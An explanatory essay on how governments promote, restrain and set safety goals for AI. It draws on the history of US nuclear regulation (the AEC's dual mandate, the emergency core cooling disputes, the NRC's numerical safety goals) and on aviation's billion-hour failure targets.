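# Government Roles in AI: Supporting and Restraining Companies, Setting Safety Goals and Funding Long-Term Strategic Analysis

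## What governments do with a new technology, and why earlier cases are consulted

Governments were involved in most of the powerful technologies of the last hundred years. The US government built the first nuclear reactor, bought most of the early microchips and paid for the network that grew into the internet. It also decided who could own uranium, which aircraft could carry passengers and which computers could be exported. Artificial intelligence (AI) has developed differently, because private companies pay for most of the work. Officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere are now deciding how much to help or restrain those companies, and many look to the older technologies for guidance.

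Most of what a government can do here falls under four terms. Promotion is action that helps an industry grow, such as research grants, purchases, subsidies, land, limits on liability or relief from rules. A plain example is the programme in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), under which more than 15 federal agencies will put research awards, data and facilities into AI for science. (Not all of this is new money. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), it comes out of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027.)

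Governments restrain an industry when they limit what it may build, sell, publish or export. They often do this through licensing, which forbids an activity until a government body approves it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department revised its licensing rules for exports of advanced AI chips, and the Trump administration withdrew the revision that May, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

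A safety goal is a level of risk, preferably stated as a number, that a technology must not exceed. Aviation regulators, for instance, want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Long-term strategic analysis is sustained study of how a technology could change security, economies and politics over a decade or more, and of what a government should do about it. After 1945, the US Air Force funded RAND, a research organisation, to do such work on bombers, missiles and nuclear war.

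### Why governments step in, and how they go wrong

Economists justify these interventions by market failure, in which companies pursuing their own profit leave everyone worse off than they need be. Basic research is the standard example. A company that pays for a scientific discovery cannot keep the whole benefit, because rivals read the paper, hire the researcher or copy the product. It sets its research budget according to its own share of the gain, so it spends less than the discovery is worth to society.

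The argument has to be narrower for AI, because the companies already spend enormous sums. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, singles out research that companies have little commercial reason to do or publish. Its examples include interpretability (finding out why a model gives its answers), reliability for military use, and neutral standards and tests. The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a similar argument in its 2025 advice to the White House, distinguishing how much money goes into a field from which kinds of research it funds. A shortfall in such research is plausible, but its size is unknown. Neither think tank measured it, and AI companies also have their own reasons to want reliable models.

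Harm to third parties is a different problem. If criminals use a company's model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they may never have bought anything from the company. Courts can make the company pay afterwards, but only if the victims can trace the damage to it, and only up to what the company owns. Its owners therefore have no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that costs ten times the company's worth than one that just bankrupts it. These limits are the case for rules that apply before the harm, such as California's 2025 law SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents.

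Competition can also discourage spending on security. If two developers have equal budgets and one spends a tenth of its money on keeping out foreign state hackers, at considerable inconvenience to its researchers, the other can skip this and release its next model first. Each might accept these measures if it knew that its rival would too, but neither wants to start. Much of the loss from a theft would also fall on the country rather than the company. IFP saw this problem in the AI industry and proposed a trade. The government would speed up permits and power supply in "Special Compute Zones", areas for computing clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and the companies would commit to much stronger security in return. This combines promotion and restraint in one contract. It works as long as a company wants the permits more than it minds the conditions, but it does nothing about competitors abroad.

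A market failure is a reason to consider government action, but the government may do worse than the market. Regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery because the industry has the experts, the data and the jobs that officials may want next, and it cares about each rule far more than the average voter does. Stanford HAI counted 102 AI witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, against 5 in 2017. Industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell to 15%. Lawmakers therefore hear industry's account most often. That isn't capture in itself, since a committee that wants to know how models work has to ask the people who build them.

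Regulators' poor information makes this worse. They rely on what a developer chooses to disclose about how it trained a model and what went wrong in its own tests. Hiring people from the industry is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the risk of capture.

Governments can also be slow. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) contains the official count of AI research in the federal budget for fiscal 2026. The Council published it in May 2026, a year after the President sent that budget to Congress and seven months into the fiscal year. In 2025 alone, private investment in AI worldwide grew by 127.5%, by Stanford HAI's count.

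### What Allen and Chan took from four technologies

Both markets and governments fail, so it is natural to ask which arrangements worked before. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan asked this about AI in the Belfer Center's 2017 study *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. They wrote it at Harvard for Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. They studied the histories of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, looking for ways to preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce catastrophic risk.

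These goals conflict. Selling a technology abroad supports commercial use but may give away the country's lead, while developing it quickly protects that lead but may raise the risk of catastrophe. The difficulty of the trade-off depends on the technology, so Allen and Chan compared other technologies on five dimensions and then scored AI on the same ones.

| Dimension | What it asks | Allen and Chan's score for AI, 2017 |
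|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | How much damage could it do? | High |
| Cost | How much money does it take to acquire? | Varied, potentially low |
| Complexity | How much expertise does it take? | Varied, potentially low |
| Dual use | How far do civilian and military uses share people, equipment and know-how? | High |
| Difficulty of espionage and monitoring | How hard is it to learn what others are doing? | High |

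Allen and Chan called AI a possible worst case because of this combination. Nuclear weapons are more destructive than anything AI had produced by 2017, but building them requires uranium or plutonium, large plants and years of work that satellites and inspectors can often detect. Nuclear controls target those requirements. A technology that is dangerous, cheap, easy to use and barely distinguishable from ordinary business has no similar requirements for governments to target. They added that precautions might still change AI's profile.

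AI has already moved closer to nuclear technology in one respect, because building a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) now requires data centres that few companies can afford and that are hard to hide. Copying a finished model still costs little, which is why IFP worries so much about theft. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, bases the choice of precedent on these features. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and has physical assets that inspectors can monitor, an international structure like the nuclear one may suit it. If it is risky but widely accessible, genetic engineering is the better precedent. Both precedents can apply at once, the nuclear one to building a model and the genetic engineering one to using a stolen or freely published model.

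Allen and Chan drew five lessons from their cases:

1. Radical technological change brings radical policy ideas. They expected governments to consider measures toward AI as extreme as those of the early nuclear decades, and some governments to adopt them.
2. Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them. An 1899 treaty banned weapons on aircraft; states soon abandoned it, and the First World War had its air war. Allen and Chan concluded that a ban on military AI was unrealistic and that safe management was the better aim.
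3. Government must both promote and restrain commercial activity. Their warning example was the Rolls-Royce Nene, a jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union.
4. Government must set formal goals for safety and provide the means to reach them. In all four cases, they found, safety improved after the government created an organisation for that purpose and gave it money, talented people and enough authority to win bureaucratic fights.
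5. The national interest changes with the technology. As biological weapons became cheaper and simpler, the United States went from developing them aggressively to giving them up. A government can also push a technology in a direction that suits it, as the United States did when it invested in stealth aircraft.

The lesson about safety organisations matters most for AI policy but is the hardest to establish from history. Governments tend to create these bodies after bad accidents, when engineers are already fixing what went wrong and the technology is maturing, so some of the improvement in safety would have happened without them. To know how much, one would want to compare a similar technology that never had such a body, but none of the four cases includes one.

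Their eleven recommendations follow fairly closely from the lessons. They include dedicated AI-safety organisations in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, research on fail-safe designs, a study of which AI applications the United States should seek to restrict by treaty, and funding for long-term strategic analysis by a sort of RAND for AI.

### Few cases, and a different paymaster

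The sample is small, with only four cases, all American. Allen and Chan chose them for their military importance and also scored them. A different selection might well have produced different lessons. Vermeer also studied nuclear technology, but alongside the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and urges caution about applying the encryption model to AI that is both accessible and dangerous, a warning Allen and Chan don't give.

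The best reply is that people reason from precedent anyway. RAND notes at the start of Vermeer's report that people already justify proposals for governing AI by saying what AI is like. A comparison on stated dimensions at least lets a reader dispute a particular score. Historians can also use the past to challenge analogies, which is one aim of RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's future does to policymakers today, so a tidy story about how they solved the problem is probably wrong.

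A single well-documented case can show that a mechanism exists, for example that an agency with two duties came to neglect one of them, but it can't show how often that happens. It is also unclear whether historical study leads to better policy. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, by Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, describes a workshop that combined historical cases with scenarios of AI's future. The paper calls the combination promising but recommends designing later workshops to test whether the history helps.

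The other objection is that governments paid for most early nuclear and aerospace work but do not pay for most work on AI. Allen and Chan put unclassified federal research on AI in 2015 at about $1.1 billion and wrote that private funding dwarfed the government's. The gap has since grown far wider. The recent federal figures below are the sum of the National Science and Technology Council's main AI budget line and the AI work it lists under other headings. The private investment figures are from CNAS for 2024 and Stanford HAI for 2025. The last row is from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, and covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI.

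| Spending in the United States | Period | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research | 2015 | 1.1 |
| Federal AI research | Fiscal 2024, actual | 3.9 |
| Federal AI research | Fiscal 2025, estimated | 4.2 |
| Federal AI research | Fiscal 2026, requested | 2.8 |
| Private investment in AI | 2024 | 109.1 |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | 285.9 |
| Capital spending by five companies | 2026, expected | up to 828 |

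These rows measure different things. The 2015 figure may not cover the same programmes as the later ones. The 2026 request is a third below the 2025 estimate, but actual spending in this field tends to exceed the request. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and other equipment rather than research itself, and not all of it is for AI. Still, a hundredth of it, spent on computing for research, would be about double the federal estimate for 2025. The private sums are also growing much faster. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the 2026 capital spending of the four largest companies at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

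The government loses its position as anchor customer, a buyer whose orders are large enough to sustain an industry and shape its products. An air force that buys most of the jet engines can write its safety requirements into the contract, and its engineers learn how the engines fail. By Stanford HAI's count, federal agencies committed about $810 million to AI in 2024 through contracts and similar agreements, roughly three-quarters of it from the Defense Department. A share of that spending would be too small to persuade any large AI company to redesign its main product.

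The objection is only partly right. Laws and export licences bind a company regardless of who finances it, and governments influence the land, permits and electricity that data centres need. Computing and biotechnology also moved from mostly public to largely private funding, so there are precedents for industries of this kind. But conditions attached to grants and purchases apply only to those who take the money, and a government that neither funds nor buys the work needs another way to find out what it involves.

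The balance could also shift again. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that four of the five companies spent more cash on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations generated. Some are looking to borrow or raise more money to cover the difference. If investors lose patience, federal contracts or loan guarantees would be worth much more to these companies than they are now, so the government could ask for more in exchange.

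## Nuclear technology: one agency to promote and to regulate

The American nuclear industry began as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it control of nuclear materials, research and weapons production. Private companies could not use atomic energy commercially, and secrecy rules kept most of them from learning how a reactor worked.

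Congress reversed course in 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies own reactors. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history by Walker and Wellock (2010), officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. These motives mattered more than the need for electricity. The Act gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The last two formed a dual mandate, a legal duty on one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety.

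Electric utilities were interested but wary, since a reactor would cost far more than a coal plant. In 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories, fund some of their own research, and let them use government fuel free for seven years. The companies would pay for construction. Five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans by August, which pleased the AEC but not the Democrats who led Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They wanted the government to build reactors itself, and their 1956 bill for six pilot plants narrowly failed. The AEC now had to show that private industry was making progress.

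### The Price-Anderson bargain

Insurance was the next obstacle. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than any other industry could get, but a bad accident could cost much more. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government stepped in. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that August, added $500 million of government cover per accident and capped liability at $560 million, though Congress could vote more. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the possible damage, and Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving industry a "blank check".

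Like the limit that bankruptcy sets, a cap weakens the owner's reason to prevent the very worst accidents, but victims can count on more money than a bankrupt utility could pay. (Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that all reactor owners must pay into after an accident, which gives each of them an interest in the others' safety.)

The Act also contained safety reforms that the AEC disliked. It made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, a permanent statutory body, made the panel's reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor. Anderson had attached these reforms to the insurance bill knowing how much the AEC wanted it. IFP now proposes a similar trade for AI data centres, in which companies receive government support in exchange for accepting restraints.

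Anderson wanted the reforms because of a reactor planned for Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a design that makes more fuel than it burns and that engineers understood much less well than ordinary water-cooled reactors. In 1956 the advisory committee told the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the plant would be safe at that site. The AEC kept the report from the governor of Michigan. It approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the company settle the safety questions before operating the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

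The 1956 decision shows how the AEC weighed doubts about safety against a visible sign of progress. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, after loose pieces of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant, though that accident doesn't show that the committee's particular doubts were right.

### Emergency core cooling, 1966 to 1973

The best-documented case concerns the emergency core cooling system. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive products in its fuel keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the core. The emergency system is meant to flood the core with new water within about a minute. Engineers were confident that in the small early plants, the containment building around the reactor would hold the radioactivity in even if this system failed.

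By the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while the industry had operated only units of about 200 megawatts or less. Manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In the summer of 1966 the advisory committee concluded that molten fuel from a large core might break through containment. It drafted a letter to the AEC calling for better emergency cooling and for designs that could survive a meltdown.

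J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), available from the NRC, describes what happened to the letter next. The commissioners asked the committee to withhold it. Their chairman, Glenn Seaborg, worried about the effect on the industry and proposed a task force instead. Half of its twelve members came from industry. In its 1967 report, the task force acknowledged that containment might fail but expressed confidence in the cooling systems. The AEC published the report but chose the least informative of several draft press releases and withdrew the report's catalogue number, making the report harder to find.

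Public safety now depended on a cooling system that nobody had tested at a realistic scale. Yet spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Milton Shaw's division of the AEC ran both this research and the development of the breeder reactor, which the commissioners and Congress wanted quickly. When money was short, Shaw favoured the breeder. The main cooling experiment, a test reactor in Idaho, fell about three years behind schedule.

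In small preliminary tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a nine-inch model core, let its water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90% of it left through the same break. The computer models used to license real cooling systems had predicted the wrong result. The tests did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real core was twelve feet long and laid out differently.

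The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim safety criteria and cancelled funding for experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where fuel rods had swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature the criteria allowed. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), which was written soon after the events and is sympathetic to the AEC's critics, says that every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. Walker and Wellock are less severe, noting that some plants would have had to run at lower power.

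Opponents of individual plants, advised by the Union of Concerned Scientists, forced the AEC to hold national hearings in 1972. These lasted 135 days and exposed a split among the AEC's own experts:

- Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that assessed these systems, had advised before the criteria came out that the computer models were not good enough to license reactors. He lost that post as the hearings began.
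- An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his reservations.
- The manager of nuclear safety at the Idaho site testified that Shaw's office had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what its tests implied for real reactors. Shaw, asked whether this was censorship, more or less agreed.

In the autumn of 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told its local licensing boards to ignore the cooling question and proceed with seventeen plants. The final rule, issued in December 1973, was only slightly stricter than the interim criteria.

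The dual mandate does not explain all of this. The White House budget office was cutting spending everywhere, and the contractor in Idaho managed the test programme poorly. The AEC may also have been right about the engineering. When the Idaho reactor finally ran its first nuclear test in 1978, the emergency cooling worked and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted, but the AEC could not have known that in 1971. The record contains little sign of commissioners ordering staff to license a plant they thought dangerous. But commissioners controlled the research budget and the release of results, and so they influenced what the regulatory staff could find out. An agency that promotes a technology can use those powers to weaken regulation without interfering in licensing decisions.

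### The split, and the accident that followed

Anderson's staff had considered separate agencies in 1956 but decided against them, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit good people. By 1973 the dual mandate had become one of the main criticisms of the AEC. After the oil embargo that winter, splitting the agency gained a different set of supporters, including President Nixon, who wanted an agency that would license reactors faster. Congress divided the AEC after much debate.

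President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over promotion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The NRC later wrote in a letter that it had "only one mission", to protect public health, safety and the environment.

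Four years later, in March 1979, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A small valve had stuck open. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down to a trickle. Containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but neither the NRC nor the industry had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. Separating regulation from promotion removed a conflict of interest, but the new regulator had inherited the old one's assumption that a serious accident would start with a large broken pipe. After 1979 the NRC set up an office to study operating data, stationed at least two inspectors at each site and tightened operator training. These measures dealt with the causes of the accident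 more directly than the separation had.

### How a numerical safety goal works

The AEC had licensed reactors on "reasonable assurance" that they posed no undue risk, without specifying how much risk was acceptable. In 1986 the NRC addressed this with two limits, which one of its later policy papers sets out. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the surrounding population, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The first limit applies to people living within a mile of the site boundary (Kadak, 2008, *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making*).

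Multiplying the percentages by the background death rates gives annual risks. Accidents of all kinds kill roughly 1 American in 2,000 each year, and cancer kills about 1 in 500.

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk from other causes | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Share allowed to the plant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest annual risk from the plant | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

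If a plant's risk were exactly at the first limit, someone who lived beside it for 80 years would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying promptly from a reactor accident.

Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million a year directly, so engineers list the ways that equipment and operators can fail, estimate how often each failure happens and combine the estimates. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, one in ten such accidents causes a large early release, and a release has a 3% chance of killing a given neighbour. Multiplying these gives an annual risk of 3 in 10 million, which is within the limit of 5 in 10 million. The first two figures correspond to benchmarks that the NRC uses in practice, partly because they are easier to check than deaths. In a fleet of about a hundred reactors that each just met the first benchmark, core damage would occur roughly once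 a century.

The method goes back to a study the AEC commissioned in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Critics said it missed many ways an accident could happen, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. The main weakness of such goals is still that a plant can meet the number on paper because an analyst left something out. The NRC's limits also cover only deaths. Radiation from the 2011 Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths, but the accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

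The goals were never binding regulations. The NRC used them mostly to decide whether a new requirement for existing plants was worth its cost. A numerical goal can therefore protect companies as well as the public, because it gives the regulator a point at which to stop adding requirements. The industry still thought the NRC's number was too strict, and many of its comments on the draft favoured 1%.

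### Weapons: the limit came early and the repairs late

Numerical limits for nuclear weapons are older. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland with four bombs aboard. Two months later Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic matters, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation, a danger that RAND analysts had written about a decade before:

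- in normal storage and handling, less than 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime;
- in an accident such as a crash or fire, less than 1 in a million per accident.

The Pentagon later listed 32 serious weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each accident had involved one weapon that met the second limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about 3 in 100,000.

Many weapons did not meet it. Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, set up a nuclear safety department in 1968 under William Stevens. His colleague Stan Spray burned, crushed and soaked weapon components to test them. Charred circuit boards could conduct electricity and melted solder could make new connections, so current might bypass a safety switch in a fire. Sandia responded by isolating the firing components behind "strong links", switches that pass current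 only after receiving a unique signal, and adding "weak links", parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977. Robert Peurifoy, a senior Sandia engineer, pressed for the military to refit or retire older weapons, and in 1974 Sandia formally warned the AEC that some weapons carried on alert aircraft did not meet the 1968 standard. The armed services did not want to spend money on old weapons that had never gone off by accident. In 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the wind kept the flames away from the missiles. The Pentagon did not take that type of missile off alert bombers until 1990.

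Walske's numbers mattered because Sandia's engineers could use them to show that a particular weapon fell short. But the engineers could not make the Air Force, their customer, pay for a repair. They had no power equivalent to that of the NRC, which can order a utility to fix a reactor or shut it down.

### Did the separate regulator stop construction?

Critics of the NRC think that the 1974 reform did more harm than the problem it was meant to fix. American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. They have ordered very few since 1978, and only two of those have entered commercial service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Regulation could plausibly have contributed to this decline. Officials take the blame for an accident but not for a plant that nobody builds, so they have a strong incentive to ask for more studies. If a rule changes halfway through construction, the builder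 may have to tear out finished work while paying interest on billions of dollars. A regulator whose only mission is nuclear safety also gets no credit if a reactor it approves reduces pollution from coal.

The dates fit this argument badly, because licensing had already slowed under the AEC as applications for much larger plants came in. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory caseload grew by about 600% and its regulatory staff by about 50%, and the average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, including those ordered before the NRC existed. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply in those years and interest rates rose. The boom had also rested on misleading prices, because General Electric and Westinghouse sold their early plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds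 of millions of dollars on them. The NRC paused licensing for about a year after Three Mile Island, then granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors over the next nine years.

Regulation still accounts for some of the cost. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour, and found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. But regulation contributes to soft costs too, because inspections and paperwork take up supervisors' time. The evidence supports the claim that the NRC made plants more expensive, but does not show that the same plants would have been built under the AEC.

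### The order of May 2025

President Trump accepted the critics' case. In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and reconsider its radiation limits. One reason he gave was that nuclear power could supply electricity to energy-intensive industries such as AI. A companion order the same day called for reactors to power AI data centres at Department of Energy sites. In June he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

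Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That comes close to restoring the dual mandate, although a president cannot repeal the 1974 Act by order.

Most of the changes arrived in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page licensing proposal in July. In September the NRC proposed a further overhaul covering existing plants as well as new applicants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The first major change became final on October 22. A company applying for a commercial licence may now rely on test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has demonstrated, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The company must identify any differences in design,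 site or hazards, and the NRC still makes its own safety judgement.

Reusing good test data is sensible, and the AEC's problem in 1971 was a lack of it. But the Energy Department descends from the AEC's promotional side, so the NRC will need to know which tests the department chose not to run, as well as the results of those it did.

In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under the new rule, described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise adds most. The committee's chairman supports the change, which will save time on routine applications. But it is hard to know in advance which applications are routine. A committee member had expected the application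 for a third reactor at Dresden, identical to one already under construction there, to be very easy, but it was one of the two that led the committee to the meltdown problem in 1966.

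## Aviation: subsidy, certification and numerical safety targets

Private inventors started American aviation, but for its first few decades the industry could not survive on private customers. By 1914, eleven years after the Wright brothers' first flight, the United States had fallen far behind Europe, where armies were buying aircraft in large numbers. In 1915, Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) with a budget of $5,000 a year.

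NACA's laboratory at Langley, Virginia, did the kind of easily copied research that companies tend to underfund. In 1928 its engineers published a design for a cowling, a streamlined cover that cut the drag of an air-cooled engine without letting it overheat. The cowling raised the top speed of a Curtiss Hawk biplane from 118 to 137 miles an hour. The engineers also measured the lift and drag of dozens of wing shapes and printed the results as a catalogue for designers.

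Airmail contracts gave early American airlines revenue. The Post Office flew the mail itself from 1918, and more than 30 of its pilots died doing so. In 1925 Congress told it to hire private contractors. For a while it paid them by weight, at rates that could exceed the postage, so some contractors mailed heavy parcels to themselves. In 1930 Congress switched to paying for space, whether or not mail filled it, which gave contractors a reason to buy bigger aircraft and sell the spare room to passengers. The Postmaster General also used the new law to steer most routes to a few large companies. President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts in 1934 and had the Army fly the mail. About a dozen airmen died within weeks, and the routes went back to private airlines under a new law that barred them from owning aircraft manufacturers.

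Military orders were far larger. American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War. In 1954 Boeing flew a jet transport prototype built with its own money, and the Air Force soon ordered a tanker based on it. Boeing could then spread much of the engineering cost over the tanker and its first jet airliner, the 707.

The manufacturers also asked to be regulated. In the early 1920s anyone could buy a war-surplus trainer for a few hundred dollars and sell rides in it, with no licence and no inspection. Crashes scared off passengers, insurers and banks, who could not tell a sound aircraft from a bad one, so manufacturers earned little from building carefully. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal licences for pilots and inspection of aircraft. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce, which gave aviation a dual mandate 28 years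 before nuclear power had one. The two duties were compatible at first, because fear of crashing was a large part of what held the business back. They conflict when passengers would not notice a safety measure or would not pay enough to cover its cost.

### One failure in a billion hours

For years, regulators mostly checked that no single fault could bring an aircraft down. That became harder as aircraft grew more complex and their systems began to affect one another. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, British officials worked out a numerical target for Concorde, and the FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The European regulator sets out the reasoning in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*:

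1. Past experience showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Aircraft systems, such as flight controls or electrical power, caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. Nobody can check this total without analysing every system together. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it.
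4. Dividing the total equally gives each condition one occurrence per billion hours.

The calculation is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. EASA concedes that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at the limit, its systems would cause one accident per million flight hours, ten times the intended rate. The starting figure of 10⁻⁶ is the accident rate airliners had already achieved when the target was set, whereas the NRC's nuclear limits start from the other risks people face.

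Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Severity of failure | Possible effect | Highest allowed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the last figure from the failure rates of parts, as they do for reactors. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But the pumps may not be independent, because a fire or a shared design error could disable both at once.

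The FAA therefore does not approve a design on its calculated probability of failure alone. No single failure may be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability, and a design does not pass if experience indicates that a catastrophic failure can happen. One of the agency's worked examples combines a hidden fault that has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present with a second fault that has a 1 in 4 million chance of occurring on a given flight. The combined probability is one in a billion, but the design fails because a rule adopted in 2024 caps the chance of the hidden fault at 1 in 1,000, to keep too many flights from taking off one fault away from disaster.

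The weakest step may be classifying how severe a failure is. Classing a failure as major instead of catastrophic makes its allowed probability 10,000 times higher, and that choice often depends on a guess about what the pilots will do.

### Investigators and shared data

Only experience can correct such guesses, and a regulator may be reluctant to learn from an accident that it helped to cause. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Commerce Department, which ran the radio beacons on the route, investigated and blamed others, including the airline. A Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation aids. Congress created an independent Air Safety Board in 1938, but it lasted only two years. A 1974 law made its eventual successor, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), fully independent of the Transportation Department. The NTSB cannot issue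 rules, but it publishes what it thinks caused an accident and what should change, and the FAA has to respond in public.

By the mid-1990s the fatal accident rate for airlines was low but had nearly stopped falling, so growing traffic would mean more fatal accidents each year. In 1997 a White House commission proposed cutting the rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. The team sorted past accidents by cause and looked for the measures that would prevent the most deaths. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the wider safety initiative, which included the team's work, addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of recent fatal airline accidents. Airlines adopted most of the measures voluntarily, whether or not a rule later required them.

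The fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). That beat the goal, although fatality risk is a slightly different measure from the accident rate. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the team, because the FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations, and a few bad accidents can change such a figure considerably. There is better evidence that the team could identify and remove particular hazards. For example, systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain had almost eliminated crashes into hillsides, but airline reports showed that they sometimes sounded when there was no danger and that pilots were learning to ignore them. Analysts found what triggered these false alarms, the team recommended two changes, and reports of them fell.

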